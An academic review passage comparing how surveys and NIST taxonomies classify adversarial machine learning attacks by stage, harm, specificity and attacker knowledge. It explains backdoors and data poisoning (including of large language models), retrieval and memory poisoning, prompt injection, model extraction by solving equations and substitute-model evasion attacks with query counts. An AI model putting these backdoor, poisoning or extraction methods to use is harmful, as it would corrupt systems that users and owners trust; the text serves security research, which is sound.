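Training a large network takes a lot of computation, so many people pay a cloud service to do it or adapt a network that someone else has trained. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a dishonest trainer can exploit this by planting a hidden flaw, called a backdoor. The attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images and changes their labels to a class they choose. The network learns to associate the trigger with that class, yet performs as well as the best networks on the customer's own test images. One network with a backdoor misread a stop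 sign that had a special sticker on it.

The attack depends on both the sticker and the backdoored network. The sticker is not designed to fool a clean network, and the backdoored network reads ordinary signs correctly, so the customer finds nothing wrong when testing it.

The 2006 axis counts any attack that influences the training data as causative, including one that also has a test-time part. It allows for that second part, since the causative attacker in the game that Barreno and colleagues described can choose test data as well. By 2010 they could cite a similar two-part attack that Newsome and colleagues had devised against Polygraph. The attacker puts an irrelevant feature into every hostile example that the system trains on, and the system learns that hostile traffic must have this feature. Hostile traffic without the feature then passes, so the trigger is the feature's absence.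 The axis does not record whether the attacker needs to control the test input.

In the SoK's scheme, a backdoor counts as a training attack, but its rank among the training capabilities depends on who plants it. An outsider who contributes marked images to a dataset uses injection, while a dishonest cloud service controls the whole training process and could use logic corruption. Someone who edits the parameters of a finished network is harder to place, because the four training capabilities involve only the data and the learning algorithm, and Papernot and colleagues define inference attacks as ones that do not tamper with the model.

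Biggio and Roli classify backdoors as "poisoning integrity attacks", in which someone tampers with either the training set or the finished model so that it makes particular errors. This definition covers an attacker who edits a finished network, but elsewhere they describe poisoning more narrowly, as injecting a small fraction of samples into the training data to increase the number of errors at test time. An attacker who edits the network injects no samples, and a good backdoor adds almost no errors until the trigger appears.

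Their formula also needs a small extension to describe backdoors. For poisoning that aims at specific errors, the attacker's set D_val contains ordinary samples with new labels. For a backdoor, it would need images with the trigger and the attacker's labels, and clean images with their correct labels, so that the network learns to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

Recent surveys of poisoning still include backdoors. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) define poisoning as any attack on the training or fine-tuning of a large language model, and cite BadNets as the first case in deep networks. They record separately whether the attacker supplies only data and the victim does the training (data poisoning), or the attacker changes the training procedure and hands over a finished model (model poisoning).

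Fendley and colleagues also record whether the attacker uses a trigger at test time, because some attacks need none. For example, an attacker might poison a language model so that it gives slanted answers to any user's question about politics, with no further action by the attacker. Of the schemes discussed here, this one classifies backdoors best because it separates what happens in training from what must happen at test time.

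Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, divide poisoning by goal into three kinds: untargeted attacks, which lower performance in general; targeted attacks, which cause errors on particular samples; and backdoors. Treating backdoors as a goal is less convincing, because a trigger is a means of control and can serve different goals. One backdoor they describe makes a model less fair to some groups without lowering its overall accuracy. They also classify tampering with a trained model's parameters separately, as a "model attack", so their subject excludes edited networks that Biggio and Roli would call poisoned.

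Surveys with a wider or narrower scope divide attacks differently. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) classifies backdoors by the stage of injection, with separate categories for poisoned data, altered parameters and triggers applied only at inference. The last category overlaps with the first, since most attackers who apply a trigger at inference have already prepared the network for it. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) classifies backdoors as integrity attacks under poisoning. But it places poisoning in a larger group of attacks that use data to affect a model, together with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety rules, so the group includes attacks at both training and test time.

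### Models that keep learning

In the terminology of 2006, an online learner is a system that continues to train on new data while in use. Barreno and colleagues warned that continued training can make causative attacks easier, since the model already changes and the attacker only has to steer the change. A gradual attack may be hard to detect. Huang and colleagues presented the older axes as a taxonomy of attacks on online learning algorithms.

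With such a system, one input can belong to both stages. A padded spam message may get past the filter today and enter its training data next week. The influence axis still works because it classifies attacks by whether the attacker affects what the model learns, regardless of when the attack occurs. Barreno and colleagues also outlined a repeated version of their game, in which each side knows what happened in earlier rounds and tries to keep its total cost low.

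The division into training and inference works less well for a model that never stops learning, because such a model never reaches inference if inference begins when the parameters stop changing. Papernot and colleagues note that an attacker can slowly alter an online learner with inputs "submitted at runtime". In their chapter on training, they discuss Kloft and Laskov's attack on a detector that recalculated its average at regular intervals from a sliding window of recent data. The attack belongs in that chapter if it is classified by its effect, but the attacker's inputs arrive while the detector is in use.

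The best-known example outside the laboratory is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because it had begun to post racist and offensive comments. Biggio and Roli cite it as a real case of poisoning. The people responsible only had to talk to the chatbot and did not need access to a training set.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, 2022), a later survey of poisoning, describes training data broadly, as data used to learn new models or to update existing ones. This would put Tay's conversations in the training stage.

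Systems built on large language models raise a further difficulty because some of them change in use while their parameters stay the same, for example by looking up documents before answering or storing notes from earlier conversations. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an attacker who alters a public web page, waits for a system to retrieve it, and uses the system's resulting behavior to gain more access. By the SoK's definition, this is an attack at inference, but the altered page can keep affecting answers for as long as the system retrieves it, much as poisoned training data would. According to the 2026 survey, the word "poisoning" alone is insufficient for such cases, because it could refer to training data, stored documents, the system's memory or the descriptions of the tools it uses. The survey divides a system's life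 into a longer series of stages, from data collection to maintenance, and gives retrieval and memory a stage of their own.

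## The attacker's goal: type of harm and the two meanings of "targeted"

An attacker who alters a road sign may want a passing car to speed up or to stop. Both attacks happen at test time and can use the same method, so classifying attacks only by stage does not distinguish them. To describe the attacker's goal, the surveys could use two axes from Barreno and colleagues, security violation and specificity. The meanings of both axes changed as researchers applied them to deep networks.

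### The lists of harms

| Work | Integrity | Availability | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2010 | Hostile inputs get through as false negatives | Denial of service, usually through false positives | No category |
| Huang and colleagues, 2011 | Hostile inputs get through as false negatives | So many errors of both kinds that the system is unusable | Privacy |
| Papernot and colleagues, 2018 | The attacker controls the model's outputs | The attacker lowers the quality or speed of the system, or blocks access to it | Confidentiality and privacy |
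| Biggio and Roli | The attacker evades detection and normal operation continues | The attacker disrupts functions that legitimate users rely on | Privacy |
| Yuan and colleagues | The model performs worse, through false positives or false negatives | Not covered | Not covered |

Papernot and colleagues start from the three properties that computer security traditionally protects (confidentiality, integrity and availability) and add privacy. They group attacks on integrity and availability, which concern the model's outputs, separately from attacks on confidentiality and privacy, which concern the model itself and its data. The attacker's methods are often the same within each group.

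Only the trust model separates confidentiality from privacy, so the same medical record can come under either. Patients have a confidentiality problem if they distrust the company that trains a diagnostic model on their records, and a privacy problem if they distrust the model's other users. The distinction helps an organization decide whom to guard against, but it is less useful for sorting published attacks, because different people can use the same method. The survey's grid of inference attacks has no confidentiality column and lists model copying under "Privacy", although the text calls it a confidentiality attack. The "Privacy" column may be left over from the preprint, which classified such probing as a privacy matter.

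The distinction between integrity and availability is not firm either. The survey's introduction defines integrity attacks as those that induce behavior the attacker chooses, and availability attacks as those where that behavior prevents legitimate users from getting meaningful outputs, so every availability attack is also an integrity attack. The survey lists lowering a model's confidence under both. Papernot and colleagues also call availability "ill defined for a model in isolation", since it makes sense only for a system that people are trying to use. Their grid has no column for it.

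This leads to a disagreement with Biggio and Roli over how to classify poisoning. In the 2012 attack on support vector machines, Biggio and two colleagues added training points chosen to raise the classifier's error rate. Papernot and colleagues discuss this attack under the heading "Targeting Integrity". Biggio and Roli class it as an availability attack, reasoning that an attacker who causes as many errors as possible is denying service.

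Biggio and Roli have the better test. They ask whether the system still works normally for its legitimate users, a question that applies to a classifier with any number of classes. Barreno and colleagues began from a similar point. Their 2010 paper first gives a classifier an integrity goal of keeping attackers away from the system's assets and an availability goal of keeping them from interfering with normal operation. It then links false negatives to the integrity goal and false positives to the availability goal. This link holds for two classes, and they left the extension to more classes for future work, warning that it was "not straightforward". Biggio and Roli made the extension by keeping the goals and dropping the link to types of error.

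### False positives and false negatives as an axis

Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, summarize the old security-violation axis as whether an adversarial example is a false positive or a false negative, which leaves out the harm. In their own taxonomy the axis becomes "adversarial falsification", and both false positives and false negatives count as attacks on integrity. Making a detector block a harmless program as malware is therefore an integrity violation in their taxonomy but an availability violation in the 2010 one.

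For malware, the new axis at least sorts errors the same way as the old one. It is harder to apply to images, because no class is the hostile one. In a well-known example reproduced in the survey, a network labels a slightly altered picture of a panda "gibbon". This is a false negative for "panda" and a false positive for "gibbon". Every mistake between two classes is both kinds of error when a network must choose one of many. Yuan and colleagues avoid this problem by relying on what a person sees. Their false negatives are pictures that a person recognizes but the network does not, and their false positives are pictures in which a person sees nothing recognizable but the network confidently names an object.

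In their table of attack methods, 17 of the 18 papers fall under false negative, so this axis is almost no help in distinguishing those 17 from one another.

The exception is *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2015), which used an evolutionary algorithm to generate images. The program picked an image, mutated it at random, and kept the result if the network was more certain of some class than it was for the best image so far. People could not recognize the resulting images, but the network classified the examples shown in the survey with at least 99.6% certainty.

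These images have been awkward for everyone:

- Yuan and colleagues list them as false positives and as non-targeted. The non-targeted entry is hard to square with their own description, in which the search finds the best image for each class. They may have meant that one run of the search covers all the classes, so that nobody has to pick one.
- Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, describe the same images as targeted, because each serves only to produce a particular label.
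- The SoK by Papernot and colleagues counts a classifier that labels noise with confidence as an integrity failure.
- Serban and colleagues set them aside, since they restrict their survey to examples that resemble real objects.

If a face-recognition lock accepted one of these patterns as a resident's face, the result would be a break-in, just as if a burglar had worn a disguise. Yuan and colleagues would classify the pattern as a false positive and the disguise as a false negative, so their axis separates two attacks that do the same damage.

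### Cars that stop, and models that leak

The two road-sign attacks come from the SoK, where Papernot and colleagues classify making a car misread a sign and accelerate as an integrity attack. They say that altering images to make the car stop at once may be a denial of service, because the owner cannot use the car. An attacker could use the same algorithm for both and change only the target label. Yuan and colleagues would call both false negatives, since a person can still read the sign.

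Biggio and Roli's definitions also separate the two, at least if the car stops often enough to be useless. But common practice has been to classify attacks by technique. In a table of goals and stages, Biggio (2022), in *AI Security*, put all test-time adversarial examples under integrity, although the stopped car fits the definition of availability.

At test time, that column contains the "sponge attack", an input designed to make a model use as much energy or time as possible. It fills a gap in the older scheme, where Barreno and colleagues had struggled to find exploratory availability attacks on systems that learn. However, Biggio describes the column as covering misclassifications that compromise normal operation, and a sponge attack need not cause any.

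Attacks that extract information have no place on an axis of false positives and false negatives, because the model may answer every query correctly. Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models by solving equations. The idea is easiest to see for logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability p:

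ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The attacker picks the inputs x and reads p from the model's answer, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights w and the constant b. If x has 20 features, there are 21 unknowns, and 21 well-chosen queries are enough to find them all. Papernot and colleagues point out that the attack becomes much harder to scale when the service returns only a label.

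Model theft mainly harms the company that owns the model. Biggio and Roli still call it a privacy violation, because their definition includes private information about the system as well as about its users. The SoK's separate category of confidentiality fits better, and model theft is the strongest argument for having that category. Models partly memorize their training data, so a stolen model can also expose the people in that data. An attacker may also want the copy only to prepare an evasion attack, which makes the theft a step toward a different goal.

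Membership inference is easier to classify because it harms a person through that person's data, and every survey that covers the attack classifies it under privacy. Learning that someone's record was in the training data could reveal, for instance, that they were a patient at a certain clinic. Shokri and colleagues (2017) used the fact that a model tends to respond differently, often with more confidence, to records it was trained on. They trained "shadow models" to stand in for the target, so that they could observe this difference on data whose membership they knew. One way they obtained data was to start from random inputs and adjust them until the target assigned them to a class with high confidence.

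Two related attacks fit less well. In one, Fredrikson and colleagues used a model that recommends doses of a medicine to infer facts about a patient's genes from the patient's stable dose. Papernot and colleagues note that the dose may reveal the genes simply because the two are strongly correlated, in which case the attack could work on someone whose record was never in the training data. That person would still lose privacy, even though the model had not leaked a record.

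Ateniese and colleagues, by contrast, inferred a statistical property of a whole training set. They made many datasets, some with the property and some without, trained a model on each, and trained another classifier to tell the two groups of models apart. When applied to a target model, this classifier may reveal a trade secret without exposing any individual. Papernot and colleagues discuss this as an attack on privacy, but under their trust model, it is a confidentiality problem if the owner fears such a leak to users.

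### The two meanings of "targeted"

A spam filter with two classes can misclassify spam only by accepting it, so an attacker who chooses the message also chooses the error. "Targeted" could therefore refer only to the input, and Barreno and colleagues used it for an attack on a particular input. Because a network with 1,000 classes can misclassify a picture in 999 ways, deep learning researchers needed a word for an attack that seeks one particular wrong answer, and many of them also used "targeted".

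Papernot and colleagues in 2015 arranged the possible goals in order of difficulty:

1. **Confidence reduction.** The network becomes less sure of its answer.
2. **Misclassification.** The network assigns the input to any class other than its original one.
3. **Targeted misclassification.** The attacker produces an input that the network assigns to a chosen class, such as a set of speckles that it reads as a digit.
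4. **Source/target misclassification.** The attacker takes a specific input, such as an image of one digit, and makes the network read it as a chosen other digit.

They designed their own attack for the fourth goal. On handwritten digits, it succeeded 97% of the time and changed about 4% of the pixels on average.

Reducing the model's confidence, the lowest step, can be enough for an attack to succeed. An intrusion detector may raise an alarm only above a certain level of confidence, so an attacker can get through by lowering that confidence, without changing the most likely label. But Serban and colleagues found that work on adversarial examples had not explored this goal.

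The steps do not form a single scale, because they vary the constraints on both the input and the output. Moving from misclassification to targeted misclassification restricts the output but lets the attacker choose the input. An attacker who can start from speckles has no original class to change and no evidence of a real digit to overcome. This is not obviously harder than making a network misclassify a given photograph.

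Later works copied the list of four goals or shortened it. Chakraborty and colleagues repeat all four and apply them to poisoning as well as evasion. Serban and colleagues merge the last two under "targeted misclassification", leaving three. The SoK's grid has two columns, one for any wrong prediction and one for a source-target one, and its text notes that the literature also calls the source-target kind "targeted". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also gives "source-target" and "targeted" as names for the same attack, so by then "targeted" was used for the fourth goal rather than the third.

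| Work | What a "targeted" attacker chooses |
|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2010 | The input |
| Papernot and colleagues, 2015 | The wrong class, with any input |
| Yuan and colleagues | The wrong class |
| Biggio and Roli | The samples, or the user or service to attack |
| *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* | The source class and the wrong class |

Yuan and colleagues use both meanings of "targeted". Their summary of the older axes defines specificity by whether an attack aims at a particular instance or a wide class of instances. Their own axis of "adversarial specificity", on the next page, concerns the wrong label the classifier outputs, and they don't mention the change. One of their examples of a targeted attack, in which an adversary makes a classifier assign all adversarial examples to one class, would be indiscriminate in the older vocabulary.

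### Separating the attack from the error

Biggio and Roli kept the older meaning of "targeted" and gave the newer one its own name. In their scheme, *attack specificity* is targeted or indiscriminate, depending on whether the attacker cares about particular samples. *Error specificity* is specific or generic, depending on whether the attacker wants a particular wrong class.

In a hypothetical office with a face-recognition lock, the network has one class for each of 50 employees and one for strangers. Any employee's face opens the front door, but only the administrator's face opens the server room.

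| | Error-specific | Error-generic |
|---|---|---|
| **Targeted** | A burglar wears printed glasses that make the lock see the administrator, and enters the server room | The burglar's glasses make the lock see any employee, which is enough for the front door |
| **Indiscriminate** | Someone sticks a patterned film over the camera, and the lock sees everyone as the administrator | The film makes the lock take each person for somebody else, and the record of who came in is worthless |

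Error specificity changes the calculation that the attacker has to do. For a generic error, the attacker raises the score of the best wrong class above that of the true class. For a specific error, with t as the chosen class, the problem becomes:

maximize f_t(x′) − [highest f_l(x′) among all other classes l]

The limits on the change stay the same. Suppose the burglar's bare face scores 5 for "stranger", 3 for an employee named Ben, 1 for the administrator and less for everyone else. The generic objective starts at 3 − 5 = −2 and the specific one at 1 − 5 = −4. Either attack succeeds when its objective rises above zero, so in this case the burglar needs a larger increase to get into the server room. Yuan and colleagues describe a method that shows why the generic attack is easier in general. The attacker runs several attacks, each aimed at a different wrong class, and keeps the one that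 needed the smallest change.

Biggio and Roli solve the evasion problem for one input at a time, so attack specificity does not appear in either objective. It only determines which inputs the attacker works on. This may be why researchers comparing algorithms on standard image sets paid attention to which wrong class an image was assigned to and lost sight of which inputs were attacked. An attacker had no reason to prefer one of their test images over another.

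A survey that keeps only error specificity, as Yuan and colleagues do, puts the burglar's glasses in the same category as the film that makes everyone pass as the administrator, even though the glasses let in one person and the film lets in anyone who walks up. Their separate entry for whether one perturbation works on many inputs captures part of this difference, but it describes the perturbation, not whom the attacker wants to affect. A scheme with only the older axis treats the burglar at the front door and the burglar at the server room as the same case, so a tester could report success against the lock after trying only the easier attack.

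Neither kind of specificity determines the type of harm. If the film made the lock classify everyone as a stranger, the attack would still be indiscriminate and error-specific, but it would harm availability by shutting the employees out. A film that makes the lock classify everyone as the administrator violates integrity instead. To identify the harm, the lock's designer has to know what each label does. The same applies to malware detection, where *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* observes that defenders may care only about malicious programs that are classified as benign.

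### NIST's taxonomies of 2019 and 2025

The division by confidentiality, integrity and availability soon became standard. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (November 2018), by the SoK's first author, Papernot, calls this division part of the "classic presentation" of the field and deliberately does not follow it.

The US standards agency NIST did not follow it either when sorting attacks in its draft taxonomy of October 2019. The draft draws mainly on five surveys, including the SoK, *Wild Patterns* and the survby Akhtar and Mian, and also uses the one by Yuan and colleagues. It sorts attacks by their target, their technique and the attacker's knowledge. It puts harm in a separate dimension, "Consequences", because the outcome also depends on the defenses and may not be what the attacker intended.

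When a spammer ruins a filter so that its owner switches it off, the draft can record the damage without deciding what the spammer really wanted. It also groups model extraction, model inversion and membership inference under "oracle" techniques, because all three rely on querying a model. This grouping does not show whether the victim is a company or a patient.

NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023 and replaced it with a new one. According to Cisco, which helped write the 2025 edition, the previous edition grouped attacks under three objectives: availability breakdown, integrity violations and privacy compromise. This list is close to the one that Huang and colleagues published in 2011 and that Biggio and Roli used.

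Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, kept the three objectives in NIST's current report and added to them. Their index first separates predictive AI, such as classifiers, from generative AI, and then files attacks mostly by objective:

| Attack | 2019 draft | 2025 index for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Technique at test time | Integrity |
| Backdoor and targeted poisoning | Poisoning, with no separate entries | Integrity |
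| General data poisoning | Technique in training | Availability |
| Wasting a model's energy or time | No entry | Availability |
| Model extraction | Oracle technique at test time | Privacy |
| Membership inference | Oracle technique at test time | Privacy |

On poisoning, the 2025 report sides with Biggio and Roli against the SoK. It also files model extraction under privacy, as they did, and has no category for confidentiality. False positives and false negatives do not appear as headings. (NIST's page for the report has noted an error on the first page of this index since June 2025.)

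Some attacks are still hard to classify by the harm they cause. In 2025 slides, Vassilev, the report's lead author, defines an availability attack as one that disrupts timely and reliable access to a model, and an integrity attack as one that causes incorrect output. A classifier ruined by poisoning still responds promptly but gives wrong output, so by these definitions it could count as an integrity failure. The index lists one form of poisoning, in which the attacker leaves the labels correct, under both objectives.

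Attacks on generative AI fit the scheme even less well. Vassilev and colleagues add "misuse" for attackers who get a model to do things its owner has tried to prevent, which may harm people who have nothing to do with the system. They list prompt injection, which manipulates a model through the text it receives, under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. Supply chain attacks have their own heading alongside these objectives, although a supply chain is a route into a system rather than a goal. The chapters on generative AI are organized mainly by technique, as the 2019 draft was, and the one on indirect prompt injection subdivides its attacks by objective.

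The word "targeted" still has two meanings. In the 2025 index it appears only in "targeted poisoning", which causes errors on chosen samples, much as Barreno and colleagues would have used it. In research on evasion it usually means that the attacker chooses which wrong class the model predicts.

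## The attacker's knowledge: white-box, black-box and what lies between

The 2006 axes do not cover what the attacker knows. The 2014 model made this knowledge one of its three parts, and by 2018 all four main surveys used it to classify attacks.

The change had technical and commercial causes. Many of the strongest attacks on deep networks followed gradients, and computing a gradient directly requires the model's architecture and parameters. Companies such as Amazon and Google had also begun to sell predictions from models that customers could query but not inspect. The narrower scope of the newer surveys mattered too. In the 2016 preprint of the SoK, Papernot and colleagues reason that attackers at test time cannot alter the training data or the model, so they differ mainly in whether they can see inside the model.

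### Where each survey draws the line

Roughly, a white-box attacker can see inside the model and a black-box attacker cannot. The surveys disagree about everyone in between. Suppose an attacker learns a network's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers, and nothing else. The four surveys treat this person in four different ways:

| Survey | White-box | Gray-box | Black-box | Attacker who knows only the architecture |
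|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Some information about the model or its training data | No category | No knowledge of the model | White-box |
| Biggio and Roli | Everything about the system | Part of it, typically the features and the kind of algorithm | No exact knowledge of any part | Gray-box |
| Yuan and colleagues | Everything about the trained network, including its training data | No category | Only the model's outputs | No category |
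| Akhtar and Mian | Parameters, architecture and training method, sometimes the data | No category | No knowledge of the parameters | Black-box |

Papernot and colleagues' threat model requires the least knowledge for an attack to count as white-box, but later in the survey they describe access as a spectrum between two extremes. Yuan and colleagues require the most knowledge, and their own examples don't meet that definition, since most of the white-box methods they review need the network's gradients but not its training data. The SoK's table covers several of the same papers and lists every white-box attack as having no access to training data.

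White-box access is plausible in practice. Papernot and colleagues point out that companies compress models and install them on smartphones, where an attacker may be able to recover the parameters by reverse engineering.

### The SoK's table of access and goals

The SoK's table of test-time attacks has six levels of access as rows and five goals as columns. In the version below, a year marks the edition that first listed a work in that cell.

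| Attacker's access | Any wrong output | Chosen wrong output | Membership inference | Training data extraction | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, direct input | 2016 | 2016 | 2018 | 2016 | Empty |
| White-box, through the pipeline | 2016 | 2016 | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Black-box, sees full output | 2016 | Empty | 2016 | 2016 | 2016 |
| Black-box, sees label only, has training data | 2016 | 2018 | Empty | Empty | 2016 |
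| Black-box, sees label only, no training data | 2016 | 2018 | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Black-box, through the pipeline | 2016 | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |

The full output is usually a probability for each class. The row for black-box attackers with training data contradicts the survey's definition, under which any information about the training data makes an attack white-box. The preprint suggests an explanation, because it counts collecting a surrogate dataset as a black-box capability.

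Fourteen of the thirty cells are empty, for different reasons. Nobody needs to extract a model they already have, so Papernot and colleagues call white-box attacks on confidentiality trivial. This is true if the attacker has the parameters, but their definition of white-box also includes attackers who know only the architecture, for whom such attacks are not trivial.

The gap under "chosen wrong output" for attackers who see the full output cannot mean that the attack is impossible. Attackers who see only labels can do it, and anyone who receives probabilities can ignore them and keep the label. A suitable attack had also appeared in 2017. Yuan and colleagues describe ZOO, in which Chen and colleagues estimated the gradient from the model's outputs f:

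∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ picks out pixel i, and h is a small change to it. Each pixel takes two queries, so estimating one full gradient for a 28-by-28 image takes 1,568. Chen's group reduced the number of queries by working on randomly chosen pixels. Their attack could target a chosen class and performed about as well as a leading white-box attack.

Other cells were filled later. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of attacks, lists membership inference and data reconstruction by attackers who see only the model's decisions. A newly filled cell does not always represent a new attack. For example, one of the three additions of 2018 is the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, which the preprint had already listed in two other cells.

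Papernot and colleagues selected representative papers and said they could not cite everything, so an empty cell in their table shows only that they placed none of their chosen works there. The table can help a researcher find a neglected combination, but an empty cell is not evidence that a defender is safe from that combination.

### Four components of knowledge

Biggio and Roli break knowledge into parts. They write what the attacker knows as

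θ = (D, X, f, w)

where D is now the training data, X the set of features, f the learning algorithm together with the objective it minimizes in training, and w the trained parameters, including settings such as the strength of a penalty term. A hat over a letter means that the attacker has only an estimate or a substitute. They name four settings:

| Setting | What the attacker has | Label |
|---|---|---|
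| Perfect knowledge | (D, X, f, w) | White-box |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | Gray-box |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | Gray-box |
| Zero knowledge | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | Black-box |

In an attack with surrogate data, the attacker knows the kind of classifier, for example that the target is a linear classifier that counts certain words. They collect similar emails, perhaps ask the target to label them, and train their own linear classifier to estimate the target's parameters, w. In an attack with a surrogate learner, they must also guess the kind of classifier. Biggio and Roli recommend assuming perfect knowledge to estimate the worst damage an attacker could do. However, if a defense hides the model's gradients, a direct attack can be weaker than one through a surrogate.

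The notation separates cases that the usual labels combine, but four settings cover only some of the sixteen possible combinations of exact and estimated parts. One missing case is (D̂, X, f, w), an attacker who has taken a model from a phone but never seen its training data. For evasion, this attacker is as dangerous as one with perfect knowledge, because the evasion formula uses the trained model's scores, not the training data. For poisoning, the data matter because the attacker has to predict what the victim will learn from them.

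The hat notation also does not show how good an estimate is. D̂ can stand for ten sketches or for a million photographs from the target's own source. Biggio and Roli include among surrogate-learner attacks those in which the attacker knows the algorithm but finds it too hard to attack directly. That entry describes the attacker's method more than their knowledge.

### The substitute-model attack

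The best-known black-box attack of the period came from a group led by the SoK's first author. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who can send inputs to a model and see the label it returns, and who has neither the model's internals nor a large training set. The attacker builds a substitute, which is another name for a surrogate model:

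1. The attacker collects a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten images of each digit.
2. They choose a type of network that suits the task.
3. They send the inputs to the target and record its labels.
4. They train the substitute on these labeled inputs.
5. They make a new input from each old one, add the new inputs to the set, and return to step 3.

Step 5 uses the formula

x_new = x + λ · sign(J(x))

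where J(x) shows how the substitute's score for the target's label responds to each pixel. Every pixel moves up or down by λ, which was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This spends the queries in directions where the substitute's output changes, so that the substitute learns roughly where the target switches from one label to another. It does not have to be an accurate classifier. When it is ready, the attacker uses its gradients to alter images and sends those images to the target.

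To test this on MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, the group uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. After 36 hours the service returned a classifier, about 95% accurate, that they could query but not inspect. They built one substitute from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The substitutes were only 81% and 67% accurate, but MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the images altered with the first and 78.72% of those altered with the second. The alterations changed pixel values by up to 0.3, and according to the group, people could still recognize the digits.

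Against Amazon's and Google's services, the group used a simpler substitute model, logistic regression. They started with 100 images and doubled the set three times, for 800 queries. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the altered images and Google's 88.94%. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) reported the same figures in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, a wider study of attacks between different types of model.

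Doubling soon becomes expensive, so the group also tried extending only a random sample of the inputs after the first few rounds. With n starting images, σ rounds of doubling and κ new inputs in each later round, ρ rounds take

n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ)

queries. For 100 images, three doublings and 400 inputs per later round, six rounds take 2,000 queries instead of 6,400. Together with a change to the step in the formula for new inputs, this raised the misclassification rate on Google's model to 97.72%.

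These results were good evidence that keeping a model's internals secret did not protect it. They are weaker evidence about an attacker who knows nothing of the data, because the group had supplied the training data themselves. The trackpad digits partly address this objection. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out a related difference between two Google products. Customers trained the one attacked in the 2016 experiment on their own data, while Google had trained the image service attacked in 2018 on large amounts of its own, yet both attacks count as black-box.

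### What a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows

Biggio and Roli list the substitute attack among those said to need no substantial knowledge of the features, algorithm or training data. But they argue that such an attacker still knows the task, the kind of features and the kind of data.

It is hard to attack a model without knowing its task. Someone who wants a wrong answer has to know what a right one would be, and Papernot, Jha and colleagues concede that the attacker needs "some partial knowledge" of the inputs and outputs. The need for this knowledge is less certain when the classifier is hidden inside a larger system, because an intruder may see how a computer network's defenses respond without knowing that any of them were trained on data.

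Biggio and Roli illustrate knowledge of the kind of feature with a malware detector that watches what a program does when it runs. Adding code that never runs will not change the detector's verdict, so the attacker must know which changes could matter. But they may learn this by trial. Xu and colleagues evaded two detectors of malicious PDF files by mutating files and using the detectors' scores to choose among the results. They needed a way to alter a PDF, but could rely largely on the scores to find which alterations worked. Biggio and Roli allow for this by writing that the attacker knows the kind of features "or has to get to know" it. This makes the premise safer but weaker, because it now describes what a successful attacker has learned by the end. With images, the attacker doesn't need to discover the kind of feature, since the features are the pixels.

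The last premise is that knowing the task reveals the kind of training data. A network that tells animals apart must have learned from pictures of animals. The MetaMind experiment supports this, since homemade digits worked nearly as well as images from the dataset itself. Papernot, Jha and colleagues tried building substitutes from random noise, but these failed to learn. However, handwritten digits are an easy case, because anyone can draw some. For a model that recognizes traffic signs, the group started from 500 or 1,000 images from the same dataset and did not test whether an outsider's photographs would work. An attacker does not always need examples to begin with. In the membership attack by Shokri and colleagues, random inputs and the target's confidence scores were enough to produce usable data.

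Biggio and Roli are right that "zero knowledge" is a poor name, but their argument also creates a problem for their own scheme. The zero-knowledge and surrogate-learner settings differ only in whether the attacker knows the features X. If every attacker on an image classifier knows that the features are pixels, the two settings are the same for images, although they call the first black-box and the second gray-box.

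### The same attack under three schemes

The SoK lists the substitute attack as black-box, with an attacker who sees only labels, has no training data and aims for any wrong output. This matches the attacker the group assumed. But Amazon's documentation indicated that its service used a form of logistic regression. An attacker who reads it has some information about the model, so the same 800 queries would count as a white-box attack by the survey's definition.

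Biggio and Roli's notation better describes an attacker who has read the manual. If the pixels count as known features, this attacker knows both X and f, so those two symbols lose their hats and the attack moves from zero knowledge to surrogate data. Knowing f can matter in practice. When Papernot, Jha and colleagues attacked a digit classifier on their own computer, a substitute with the same architecture fooled it 76% of the time, while eight with other architectures fooled it between 43% and 66% of the time. They describe the effect of architecture as limited, and the gap narrowed in a later test, but a scheme with only two labels cannot record the difference.

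Yuan and colleagues use only two labels, white-box and black-box. Of the 18 papers in their table of attack methods, 15 are white-box and 4 are black-box, with one paper in both groups. The substitute attack is black-box by their definition, but it is not in the table. They cite only the follow-up paper and discuss substitutes in a later chapter on transferability.

The surveys classify an attack by Liu and colleagues inconsistently. Liu and colleagues made adversarial images using several networks they knew completely, then used the images to fool Clarifai, a commercial service whose model they could not inspect. Yuan and colleagues call this a successful black-box attack, but their table lists the paper as white-box only. The SoK puts it in a black-box row. Both labels make sense, because the attackers had full knowledge of the networks they used to make the images and none of the one they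 wanted to fool.

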